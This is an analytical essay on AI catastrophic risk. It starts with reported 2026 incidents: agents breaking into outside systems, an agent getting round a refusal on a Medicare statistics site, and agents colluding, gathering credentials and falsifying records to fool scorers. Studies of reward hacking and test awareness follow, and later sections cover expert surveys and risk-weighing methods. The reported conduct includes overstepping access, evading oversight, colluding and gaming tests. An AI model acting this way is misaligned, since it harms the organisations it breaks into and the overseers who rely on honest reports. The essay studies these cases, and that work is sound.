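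AISI could not establish when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. Some agents had faulty instructions that made the challenge look impossible to solve legitimately, but others went outside the challenge even though they had everything they needed to solve it.

The fourth case began on 18 June, before the other three became public, when an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the agent was internal, lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, and had the task of researching medical spending. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, OpenAI described the work as an internal evaluation. The agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no sign that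 it reached patients' records. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

This was the least sophisticated of the four incidents, but it is the most informative in one respect, because nobody had asked the Medicare agent to hack anything. It met a refusal while looking for figures and found a way around it. In the other three incidents, the testers had asked the models to hack something, and the models went too far.

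None of the four cases involved a deployed system, so they are weak evidence of how often ordinary users encounter such behaviour. The rates also vary widely with the conditions. Anthropic's first search found break-ins in about one run in 23,500, while AISI found unauthorised actions in one run in 12.

### Experiments on cheating and test awareness

Controlled tests give a better idea of what produces this behaviour. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR gave OpenAI's o3 model two sets of programming and research tasks and looked for runs in which it exploited the scoring instead of doing the work. It cheated in 39 of 128 attempts at one set (30%) but only 8 of 1,087 at the other (0.7%). METR thought the rates probably differed because o3 could see the scoring code in the first set. When METR asked o3 after it had cheated whether it had acted as the user intended, it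 answered no all ten times.

That result is relevant to Thorstad's conversation with GPT-4o, which gave sensible moral answers about curing cancer, because a model can correctly describe what its user wants and still do something else. Later models still cheat. According to a published summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating.

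Models can also often tell a test from ordinary use. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models which were which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning that given one test and one real conversation, it would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time. People scored 0.92, and guessing would score 0.5.

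Good test results are harder to interpret when a model can detect that it is being tested. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, trained o3 to apply written rules against covert misconduct. Across 26 kinds of test, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's reasoning often mentioned that it was being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced misconduct. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when the model does not identify its situation as a test.

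Mythos 5 made the opposite mistake. It caused damage because it took the real internet for a test. Making tests more realistic cannot solve both problems, because a model that has learned that realistic scenarios are often staged has more reason to treat a real company as part of a test.

### The case for an early confirmation

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, thinks these incidents confirm the theory of misaligned agents early and on a small scale. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) compared the attack with the cheating known six months before, when single agents altered a test or opened an answer file. She felt that the attack was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expected that within another six months, agents would be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. In her scenario, that operation draws in newer models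 and gradually takes over the company as people hand more of its work to AI.

The agents' choice of goals is the best support for this reading. According to OpenAI, some stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the whole group. Nobody had given them that aim. This is instrumental convergence in a real system, and it supports the claim Thorstad calls Goal Pursuit, that intelligent agents will probably seek such means.

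The attack also gives some support to Karnofsky's assumption, made without evidence, that AI systems would cooperate against people. Hundreds of agents did so, although OpenAI had tried to keep them apart. Some ended their own runs to gain information for the others. OpenAI thinks the cooperation generalized from training that taught agents to work in teams.

A commenter on Cotra's essay proposed what they considered a simpler explanation, that the agents were trying very hard to complete a task and that communicating and hiding information helped them do it. This explanation overlaps with instrumental convergence, which predicts that agents will seek whatever helps them complete a task.

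It is harder to tell how far the agents would have gone. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit requires agents to seek enough power to disempower humanity, and these agents were trying to get a passing mark. They tried to falsify records of their own work, but mostly to fool an automatic scorer. Greenblatt (2026), another of the investigators, wrote in a summary with the same title as the METR report that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". Cotra replies that they could easily have concentrated on human investigators if people had been the obstacle. This is plausible, but it is a prediction about a different situation. Nobody can yet measure progress on the scale that "more than 50% of the way" implies, either.

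### The case for ordinary engineering failures

Others regard the incidents as failures of testing and security that companies can fix. Albert Zomaya, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, warned in Science Media Centre's *Expert Reaction* that the phrase "going rogue" wrongly suggests a machine has developed a mind or motive of its own. Anthropic considers its own three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure, because it had told the models they were in a simulation.

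OpenAI made many ordinary mistakes. Staff saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the warning did not reach the people who dealt with the outage the agents caused in July. On 27 June, staff investigated suspicious activity, traced it to the hacking test and decided the test could continue. OpenAI already had software that reads models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but was not running it on these tests. The company calculates that the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

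OpenAI also built a new test of how readily its models attack the computers around them. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the models ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. A reduction that large from measures already in use is good evidence that the models' behaviour depends strongly on the conditions they run in. It is less clear whether the reduction would last, because OpenAI designed the test and chose the remedy, and models may learn to recognise this test too.

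The engineering reading fits the Anthropic cases best, since a correct description of the network might have prevented most of them. It fits the Hugging Face case less well, because the agents there knew they were attacking an outside company, and better information would not have stopped them. OpenAI lists misalignment among the causes. It found that attempts to probe forbidden parts of the system had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training then rewarded those attempts.

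About a decade ago, a program in a boat-racing game learned to cheat by circling and collecting the same targets over and over instead of finishing the race. Developers have corrected many such tricks since then, but the tricks have become more complicated. Marklund and colleagues are right that most known cases were harmless and that developers could usually correct them. But a company can only correct the problems it notices. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI's chief strategy officer agreed that the Medicare break-in might never have become known if his company had not reported it. OpenAI has now told more than 100 organisations about similar incidents.

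### Continuity and the first failure that matters

Both readings assume that the failures of existing systems resemble those of much stronger ones. Boaz Barak gives reasons for optimism if they do. In *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* (2025), written while he worked at OpenAI, he argued that detecting bad behaviour matters more than preventing all of it, and that humanity could survive an unaligned superintelligence. Both claims are easier to accept if AI improves gradually. Developers would then see a fault in a system that can do only limited damage and correct it before building the next one. Any misaligned system would also face many others of similar strength that worked for people.

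The incidents of 2026 partly fit that picture. Nobody died, the companies published long accounts, and AISI began to tighten its controls on internet access. OpenAI postponed its largest planned training run. If every generation of AI fails at a scale humanity can survive, people will have many chances to learn.

MIRI expects a discontinuity at the point where people can no longer switch a system off, so it thinks there may be no second try. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot reach for repairs after launch.

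The dispute is partly about whether smooth growth in AI's abilities would bring smooth growth in their consequences. It may not. A river can rise by a centimetre an hour and do no damage for days, until it comes over the flood bank. MIRI's argument requires only a threshold of this kind, so evidence of steady progress does not refute it. Barak would have to answer that the threshold rises too, because defenders also gain better AI. Whether it rises fast enough is unknown, though the agents at Hugging Face worked for days before anyone at OpenAI connected them with the attack.

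Correcting faults may also cause a break between the record of earlier models and the behavior of later ones. Suppose developers find ten bad habits in a model and train away the eight that show up in tests. The next model looks much safer, but all its remaining faults are ones that tests miss. This is a serious objection to relying on a record of steady improvement, and the experiments on test awareness strengthen it. It does not apply equally to every fault, since researchers can also look for problems in a model's reasoning or internal workings.

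People who expect a break between weak and strong AI systems have to apply it consistently. If the behaviour of weak systems is no evidence about strong ones, then neither the break-in at Hugging Face nor a well-behaved chatbot should change our view of superintelligence. MIRI can fairly give bad behaviour somewhat more weight than good behaviour, because an aligned system and a deceptive one would both behave well under observation, while bad behaviour is harder to explain if training had succeeded. But then bad behaviour in weak systems is evidence about superintelligence, so the break cannot be complete.

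### How far one incident should change an opinion

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate the effect of new evidence on a belief. Let *H* be the claim that a misaligned superintelligence will disempower humanity, and *E* an incident like the one at Hugging Face. In terms of odds, the rule is:

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not }H\mid E)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid\text{not }H)}$$

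The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the incident if *H* is true divided by its probability if *H* is false. Suppose someone thinks there was a 60% chance of such an incident by 2026 if the world is heading for that outcome, and a 20% chance if it is not. The ratio is then 3.

A person who starts at 1% has odds of 1 to 99, which triple to 3 to 99, or about 2.9%. A person who starts at 30% has odds of 3 to 7, which triple to 9 to 7, or about 56%. The same incident raises the first person's probability by about two percentage points and the second person's by about 26.

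| Likelihood ratio | Someone who starts at 1% | Someone who starts at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the incident says nothing) | 1% | 30% |
| 1.5 | 1.5% | 39% |
| 3 | 2.9% | 56% |
| 10 | 9.2% | 81% |

The three readings differ mainly over the ratio. Someone who expects a complete break between existing systems and superintelligence would put it at 1. Someone who blames ordinary mistakes might choose 1.5, because careless testing would produce such incidents whether or not superintelligence is dangerous. A ratio of 10 requires the incident to have been very unlikely if superintelligence is safe, which is hard to defend because OpenAI was running tens of thousands of persistent agents with safeguards off, many of them on impossible tasks. A ratio between 1.5 and 3 seems more reasonable, although nobody can measure it.

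Even a ratio of 3 may overstate the effect on *H*, because part of the doubt is about whether anyone will build a superintelligence, and the incident is weak evidence about that. Suppose the person at 30% thinks there is a 60% chance that somebody builds one and a 50% chance that it would then disempower humanity. Applying the ratio only to the second number raises it to 75%, which raises the probability of *H* to 45% rather than 56%. If the person at 1% assigns 10% to each step, their probability of *H* rises to 2.5%.

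The four cases also share too many causes to justify multiplying by 3 once for each case, which would give a ratio of 81 and take the first person from 1% to 45%. They involve models from two companies that use similar training, and the usual safeguards were off in every case. Anthropic found its incidents because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. Once people know that persistent agents with weak safeguards break into things, another example should surprise them less.

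### What would favour each reading

Further incidents would be much more informative if they happened under different conditions. If agents in deployed systems, with ordinary tasks and working safeguards, began to collect access they had no use for, that would support the reading that such incidents confirm the theory. The support would be stronger if the agents hid this from people and not just from scoring software. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent investigators to ask whether agents tried to deceive people, whether they colluded and whether they would have done worse in other circumstances. If the answers were yes, that would also support this reading.

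If the engineering reading is right, specific repairs should work and keep working. It would be strong evidence for this reading if developers stopped rewarding forbidden probing during training and the next models no longer did it, even in unfamiliar tests they could not distinguish from ordinary use. It would also support the reading if models reported that a task was impossible and stopped. If the same behaviour returned in a new form after each repair, that would count against the reading.

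A break is harder to test for in advance, because it concerns what happens once a system is too strong to correct. But researchers could predict how each new generation of models will behave from the behaviour of the last, and record those predictions beforehand. If the predictions held through large increases in ability, continuity would become more credible. A break would look more likely if serious misbehaviour appeared in one generation without any trace in the previous one, or if researchers found hidden aims inside a model that had passed every behavioural test. Researchers could not use a long run of clean test results to tell continuity from deception unless they could show that the models had not recognised the tests.

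## How experts and the public rank the risks

Tests of existing systems cannot yet show how dangerous a superintelligence would be, so people often turn to surveys of experts, whose results seem to conflict. In one survey, specialists gave a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030. In another, superforecasters gave about a 0.4% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Much of the difference comes from the questions, since a financial loss of $100 billion counted as a catastrophe in the first survey. Neither survey was about unlimited compute, so any superintelligence the respondents had in mind was a physically possible one.

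### The Delphi study

In a *Delphi study*, experts answer the same questions several times. Between rounds they read one another's anonymous answers and reasons, so they can clear up misunderstandings and change their minds without deferring to the most famous among them.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used this method with 272 people from 37 countries who had worked on AI risk. Most came from universities and other research organisations, and nine worked for leading AI companies. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

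The study covered 24 risks, from discrimination and loss of privacy to weapons and AI systems that pursue their own goals. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm that might occur by September 2030:

| Level | Deaths or injuries | Financial loss | Harm to democracy |
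|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations |
| 2. Minor | Injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | Global collapse of democracy |

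The full scale covered ten kinds of harm, including damage to infrastructure, the environment and privacy. According to MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, if a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts had to use the highest level that applied. So a cyberattack that killed nobody but cost $100 billion would count as catastrophic.

An expert who gave the five levels 10, 20, 30, 25 and 15 points would be assigning a 15% chance of catastrophe. The average level, weighted by those points, would be 3.15. Saeri and colleagues ranked the risks by this average, which they call the mean severity.

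The experts did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make sensible and cost-effective efforts. The researchers did not say what these efforts would be, so one expert may have imagined voluntary safety tests and another a strict licensing law.

### What the experts feared most

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. These five had the highest mean severity. The mitigated figure for false information comes from PPC Land, a marketing news site, and the other figures come from the study.

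| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 (95% interval) | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 7% |

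"Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from AI systems that are good at things like deception, hacking, designing weapons or copying themselves, whether the cause is a criminal, a misaligned system or an accident. "Competitive dynamics" means companies or countries releasing unsafe systems because they are racing one another.

The intervals show roughly how much the panel's average might have varied with a different sample of similar experts, not how likely the experts are to be right. The five mean severities are so close that their order is not very informative.

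The probabilities also cannot be combined into one figure, because the categories overlap and the risks are not independent, as the researchers warn in MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). For example, an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Eighteen risks of 10% each would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe (1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85) only if they were independent.

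The experts expected mitigations to reduce every risk, but they still put five above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). One expert thought power centralisation would persist because the companies developing AI are also best placed to profit from it.

Saeri and colleagues point out that many safety frameworks, such as those for dams, would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. This is a fair reason for concern, but the comparison is inexact because engineers can base their estimates for a dam partly on inspections and records of other dams that failed, while the Delphi figures are the panel's beliefs. The researchers also say that 10% is only a reference level.

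The panel also rated AI users and the wider public as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly every risk. It gave the most responsibility for dealing with the risks to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues argue that voluntary action will not be enough, because a company that slows down to make its systems safer bears the burden itself while everyone shares the benefit.

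A separate question let all 272 experts choose up to three risks that concerned them most, including risks outside their own field:

| Risk | Share of experts who chose it |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Power centralisation | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of consensus reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

"Loss of consensus reality" means that people no longer agree on basic facts because AI feeds them personalised misinformation. No risk came close to a majority. Competitive dynamics tied for the highest severity but was not among the five most common choices, so the experts' top risk depends on which question someone is quoting. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth by how often experts chose it but twentieth by severity. The difference may show that experts worry more about dangers outside their own field, or that they care about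 things the severity scale doesn't measure.

### Where misalignment and present harms fall

Misalignment was not among the five most severe risks or the five most common concerns. But the panel gave it about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, higher than the chance it gave false information, which ranked in the top five by mean severity. Mean severity also counts milder outcomes, so the lower ranking implies that the panel expected misalignment to do somewhat less harm than false information in outcomes short of catastrophe.

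The category also covers only part of the concern about misaligned AI, because a misaligned system that hacked or deceived people would be counted under dangerous capabilities as well. One expert thought that by 2030, AI would be able to complete engineering tasks that take a person 40 to 80 hours, including sustained attacks on critical infrastructure. Another denied that AI could have goals of its own.

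The panel expected pragmatic mitigations to roughly halve the chance of a catastrophe from misalignment, to 9%. MIRI would be unlikely to agree that modest measures could achieve so much in five years, since it thinks aligning a superintelligence may take generations. The panel may have been thinking mainly of systems not much stronger than existing ones, which companies can restrict and monitor. The study's questions did not cover which measures would work, so its results cannot settle the disagreement.

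Everyday harms scored higher than many people would expect. Even with mitigations, the panel gave each of the 24 risks, including discrimination, toxic content and loss of privacy, at least a 5% chance of reaching the catastrophic level. The scale counts the worldwide total of harms such as unfair lending decisions, and it includes "systemic oppression at global scale". One expert was sure that biased AI in hiring, insurance and lending already costs more than $2 billion a year. Another gave discrimination a 70% chance of substantial harm, a 30% chance of severe harm and no chance of catastrophic harm.

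It is unclear how much of this harm the experts attributed to AI. A reader of Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a summary by one of the researchers, asked whether the probabilities would change much if they covered all causes. Suppose there is a 15% chance of a $100 billion cyberattack without AI and a 20% chance with it. AI then adds five percentage points, but an expert might still answer 20%. One panellist similarly asked whether to count all the harm or only the difference from a world without AI.

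### Why this is a poor test of superintelligence

The researchers chose a five-year period so that experts could base their answers on visible trends. This makes sense for fraud or cyberattacks, but it excludes most of what MIRI fears. An expert who is certain that superintelligence will arrive in 2035, and thinks it will then have a 50% chance of killing everyone, would give it no chance of causing a catastrophe before September 2030. An expert who thinks superintelligence is impossible but sees a 20% chance of a $100 billion cyberattack by 2030 would look more worried.

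Another problem is that the top level of the severity scale covers losses of very different sizes. Hurricane Katrina caused over $100 billion of damage in 2005, so a loss of that size and the extinction of humanity both count as level 5. Even by deaths alone, the level runs from one million to eight billion. A 20% chance of one million deaths is an expected loss of 200,000 lives, while a 1% chance of extinction is an expected loss of 80 million, or 400 times as many. On the Delphi scale, the first danger would score 20 points at the top level and the second only one.

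The study therefore offers little support for either putting superintelligence first or ranking it lower, because the 21.5% is not the chance of losing control of the world, and misalignment's absence from the top five does not establish how dangerous superintelligence would be. The results are more useful for deciding which dangers need attention before 2030. Several of the highest-rated ones, such as weapons and the concentration of power, do not require a superintelligence.

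### Estimates of extinction

Other surveys include direct questions about extinction. In 2022 the US-based Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Superforecasters and specialists in particular dangers made predictions, tried to persuade one another and could then revise their predictions.

Saeri and colleagues cite the tournament's best-known result, that the median specialist gave a roughly 3% chance that AI will cause human extinction this century. The median superforecaster gave about 0.4%. Estimates of the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%.

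The research project AI Impacts reported higher figures. In 2023 it surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. It asked one group of them how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5%.

| Survey | Respondents | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi study, 2025 | AI risk specialists | Over 1 million deaths, a $100 billion loss or similar harm from dangerous capabilities by 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |
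| Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters and specialists | At least 800 million deaths from AI by 2030 | 0.01% to 0.35% |
| Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | Specialists | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% (median) |
| Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.4% (median) |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | AI researchers | Extinction or similar loss of power, with no deadline | 5% (median) |

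The Delphi study's figure for 2030 is at least 60 times the tournament's. Someone could consistently accept both figures, because the tournament set a death threshold for catastrophe 800 times as high and did not count purely financial losses.

Survey results also depend on whether the mean or the median is reported. If nine people say 1% and one says 90%, the median is 1% but the mean is 9.9%. In the AI Impacts survey, the median was 5% and the mean about 16%, because a minority gave very high figures. The Delphi study's 21.5% is a mean, so the typical expert on the panel may have given a lower figure.

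The wording of a question can also change the answer. AI Impacts asked another group of researchers how likely it was that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. Their median answer was 10%, compared with 5% for the more general question. The two medians are inconsistent, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction and can't be more likely than all of them together. The groups contained different people, so no individual necessarily gave inconsistent answers. Mentioning a specific cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. A difference between 5% and 10% in surveys like these is therefore weak evidence of a real difference in opinion.

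### Why specialists and forecasters disagree

The tournament's specialists gave a figure about eight times as high as the superforecasters did. Both groups answered the same question, so wording cannot explain the difference. One explanation is that the specialists know more about AI. Another is that people who already fear a technology are more likely to study its dangers.

The Delphi panel may have a similar bias. Saeri and colleagues tracked responses from 826 people who were invited directly or nominated by other experts, and 163 (20%) took part. Others put themselves forward through a public form. Suppose half of all experts would answer 2% and the other half 20%, so the true average is 11%. If the experts who would answer 20% are three times as likely to respond, the survey's average rises to 15.5%. Asking people to rate only their own specialities could increase the bias. Saeri and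 colleagues acknowledge these problems and add that 79% of their panel came from Europe or North America.

Superforecasters have a better record of assigning accurate probabilities, but they earned it mostly on questions that were settled within a few years. They often start from how frequently something has happened before. This works well for elections and wars, but there is no past frequency for extinction by AI. Relying on past frequencies may also make superforecasters too slow to recognise something new.

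In 2022 the tournament's superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. This is some reason to give less weight to the superforecasters' reassurance about AI, though people who underestimate how fast AI learns mathematics can still be right that it will not kill everyone.

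In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 people who were worried about AI debate 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, for eight weeks. By the end, the median worried participant still put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at about 20%, and the median sceptic put it at about 0.1%, so misunderstanding was evidently not the main cause of their disagreement. The worried participants gave more weight to arguments about how advanced AI would behave, while the sceptics thought that changes this dramatic usually take much longer and that people would respond to problems along the way.

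Neither specialists nor superforecasters have a record of predicting extinction, so neither group's estimate should replace the other's. The surveys show that many informed people consider the danger too large to ignore. Even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.4% implies an expected loss of about 32 million of the people alive today.

### What the public puts first

Critics such as the editors of *Nature* complain that talk of extinction distracts people from present harm. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested part of this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The two political scientists registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a convenient result afterwards.

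Hoes and Gilardi ran the experiments in February, May and June 2024. Participants in the first and third were American, and half of those in the second were British. In each experiment, one group read five headlines and short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate dangers, a third read about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in writing would not affect the results.

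The participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. People in every group of the June experiment thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. Hoes and Gilardi list ethical problems, bias, misinformation and job losses as the public's most pressing concerns.

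These ratings show that people find present harms more believable, but not that they want governments to deal with those harms first, and they do not quite show how people would rank the risks if they had to choose. Someone who expects superintelligence in twenty years could reasonably consider disaster unlikely within ten. Participants also gave existential risks and immediate harms about the same rating for impact, so the impact scale cannot be measuring how many people each would harm.

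### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harm

If reading about extinction distracted people from immediate harms, those who read such headlines should have rated these harms lower than the control group did. The table gives the average differences between the two groups. "Unclear" means the difference could easily be due to chance once Hoes and Gilardi allowed for the number of hypotheses they tested.

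| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | Not reported | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not reported | +0.12, unclear |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not reported | +0.36, unclear | +0.07, unclear |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not reported | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, unclear |

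The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing an existential catastrophe. They did not consistently reduce worry about immediate harms, and in February they made people think AI was more capable of causing those harms too.

The best evidence for distraction is the fall of 0.42 points in May, which narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance and did not recur in the larger June experiment. It may well have been a fluke, because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and even if none of the effects were real, about three or four tests would pass that threshold by chance. But the June experiment had no British participants, so it did not repeat the May one exactly.

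These results are good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines does not make people stop caring about bias or misinformation. They are much weaker evidence about the effects of years of such coverage, since participants read five headlines once and answered soon afterwards. The ratings also do not measure money, legislation or research effort. The distraction claim is most plausible for those resources because they are limited, whereas a person can rate both dangers nine out of ten.

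Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, looked at evidence that bears more directly on money and legislation. They broke the distraction claim into four supposed effects of talk about extinction and found little support for any of them:

- *It increases hype and investment.* Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold to $25.2 billion in 2023. Swoboda and colleagues think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear better than the fear explains the investment.
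- *It lets technology executives dominate policy.* Executives do have great influence, but they already had money and power. Tobacco and energy companies also dominated debates about their products, usually by playing down the dangers.
- *It lets companies steer discussion towards the future.* Companies still react to present failures that damage their brands. In 2024 Google withdrew an image generator after it produced historically inaccurate pictures.
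- *It leads politicians to legislate for the future.* California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models.

The seven researchers add that concern about extinction may draw attention to other risks too. They cite evidence from 2023 that, as warnings about extinction spread, AI ethics organisations continued to receive funding and public interest in AI ethics held steady or grew. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, so he is not a neutral party. But the evidence is public, and other people can check it.

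This evidence weighs against the strong claim that warnings about extinction have pushed present harms off the agenda. It cannot rule out the weaker claim that present harms would have received more attention without those warnings. Suppose funding for work on AI ethics rose from $10 million to $15 million, but would have reached $20 million without the warnings. The warnings would have cost the field $5 million even though its budget grew. Examples such as Newsom's bills have the same limitation, because nobody knows what California would have passed without the debate about catastrophe.

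Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs exist. Someone worried about bias might want developers to spend more on cleaning training data, which someone worried about extinction might consider useless against a misaligned superintelligence. To measure these trade-offs, researchers would have to track particular budgets and people. They could check whether funders that began supporting work on extinction cut their grants for present harms more than similar funders did, or whether legislative committees that held hearings on superintelligence then spent less time on discrimination and fraud.

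## How to weigh an uncertain catastrophe against harm that is certain

People who agree on how likely a catastrophe is and how many it would kill can still disagree about whether preventing it should take priority over preventing harm that is certain. They may be using different rules to combine probability with severity, and every rule has drawbacks.

Suppose deployed systems are certain to cause 10,000 deaths a year for 20 years, or 200,000 in total. Suppose also that, with probability *p*, a superintelligence kills all 8 billion people alive during the same period. Its compute is finite, since nobody could build a superintelligence with unbounded compute.

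### Expected loss

The expected loss from deployed systems is 200,000 lives, and the expected loss from superintelligence is 8 billion multiplied by *p*. The two are equal when:

$$p=\frac{200{,}000}{8{,}000{,}000{,}000}=0.000025$$

That is 1 in 40,000. Above this break-even point superintelligence ranks first, and below it deployed systems do.

| Probability *p* | Expected deaths from superintelligence | Compared with deployed systems |
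|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | One twenty-fifth |
| 1 in 40,000 | 200,000 | Equal |
| 0.4% | 32 million | 160 times as many |
| 1% | 80 million | 400 times as many |
| 5% | 400 million | 2,000 times as many |

Even the superforecasters' median of 0.4% is far above the break-even point. Counting each present death ten times, because the victims are already badly off, raises the break-even point only to 1 in 4,000, or 0.025%.

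Counting future generations lowers the break-even probability. If 80 billion people would live in the future if humanity survived, extinction would mean losing 88 billion lives, and the break-even probability falls to 1 in 440,000. If 10¹⁶ people would live, it falls to about 1 in 50 billion.

Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that democratic governments cannot base their policy on this kind of reasoning, because it implies that humanity should reduce existential risk even if doing so requires extreme sacrifices from people alive now. They argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes. Likewise, in the example, counting future generations changes the ranking only if *p* is below 1 in 40,000.

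### Risk matrices

Many organisations avoid exact probabilities by using a *risk matrix*, a grid with bands of likelihood on one side and bands of severity on the other. A common version scores likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two scores. Such a matrix could have likelihood bands from "under 5%" to "over 80%" and use the severity levels of the Delphi study, the highest of which starts at one million deaths.

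Deployed systems score 5 for likelihood and 4 for severity, which multiply to 20. If *p* is 1%, superintelligence scores 1 for likelihood and 5 for severity, which multiply to only 5, although its expected loss is 400 times that of deployed systems. It would also score 5 if *p* were one in a billion. The bands are so wide that they hide the differences in likelihood and severity that decide which risk ranks higher.

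Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu examined a more serious criticism, which the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox made in 2008. When the more likely dangers are also the less severe ones, a matrix can rank them less accurately than random ordering would. For example, a matrix might divide probability at 50% and severity at 50 deaths. A danger with a 40% chance of killing 35 people is below both thresholds, so the matrix rates it "low". A danger with a 60% chance of killing 15 people is above the probability threshold, so the matrix rates it "medium". But the "low" danger has an expected loss of 14 lives, and the "medium" one has an expected loss of only 9.

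Comparing deployed systems with superintelligence means weighing likely harms against a severe but less likely one. Vatanpour and colleagues accept that a risk matrix can help people discuss which risks are high and which are low, but it is a poor way to choose between two risks this different.

The World Internet Conference sets no numerical thresholds for its grid of urgency and consequences. This avoids false precision, but two officials could put the same danger in different boxes and have no agreed way to settle who was right.

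### A low bar for taking a risk seriously

Price's "big bang, low bar" rule concerns which risks deserve attention rather than which should come first. He draws on the philosopher Heather Douglas, who compares hospitals with courts. An emergency room accepts many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while a court lets some guilty people go free to avoid convicting an innocent one. In each case, the burden of proof depends on which mistake is worse. Wrongly dismissing a risk of extinction is much worse than investigating it needlessly, so Price puts the burden on those who would dismiss it.

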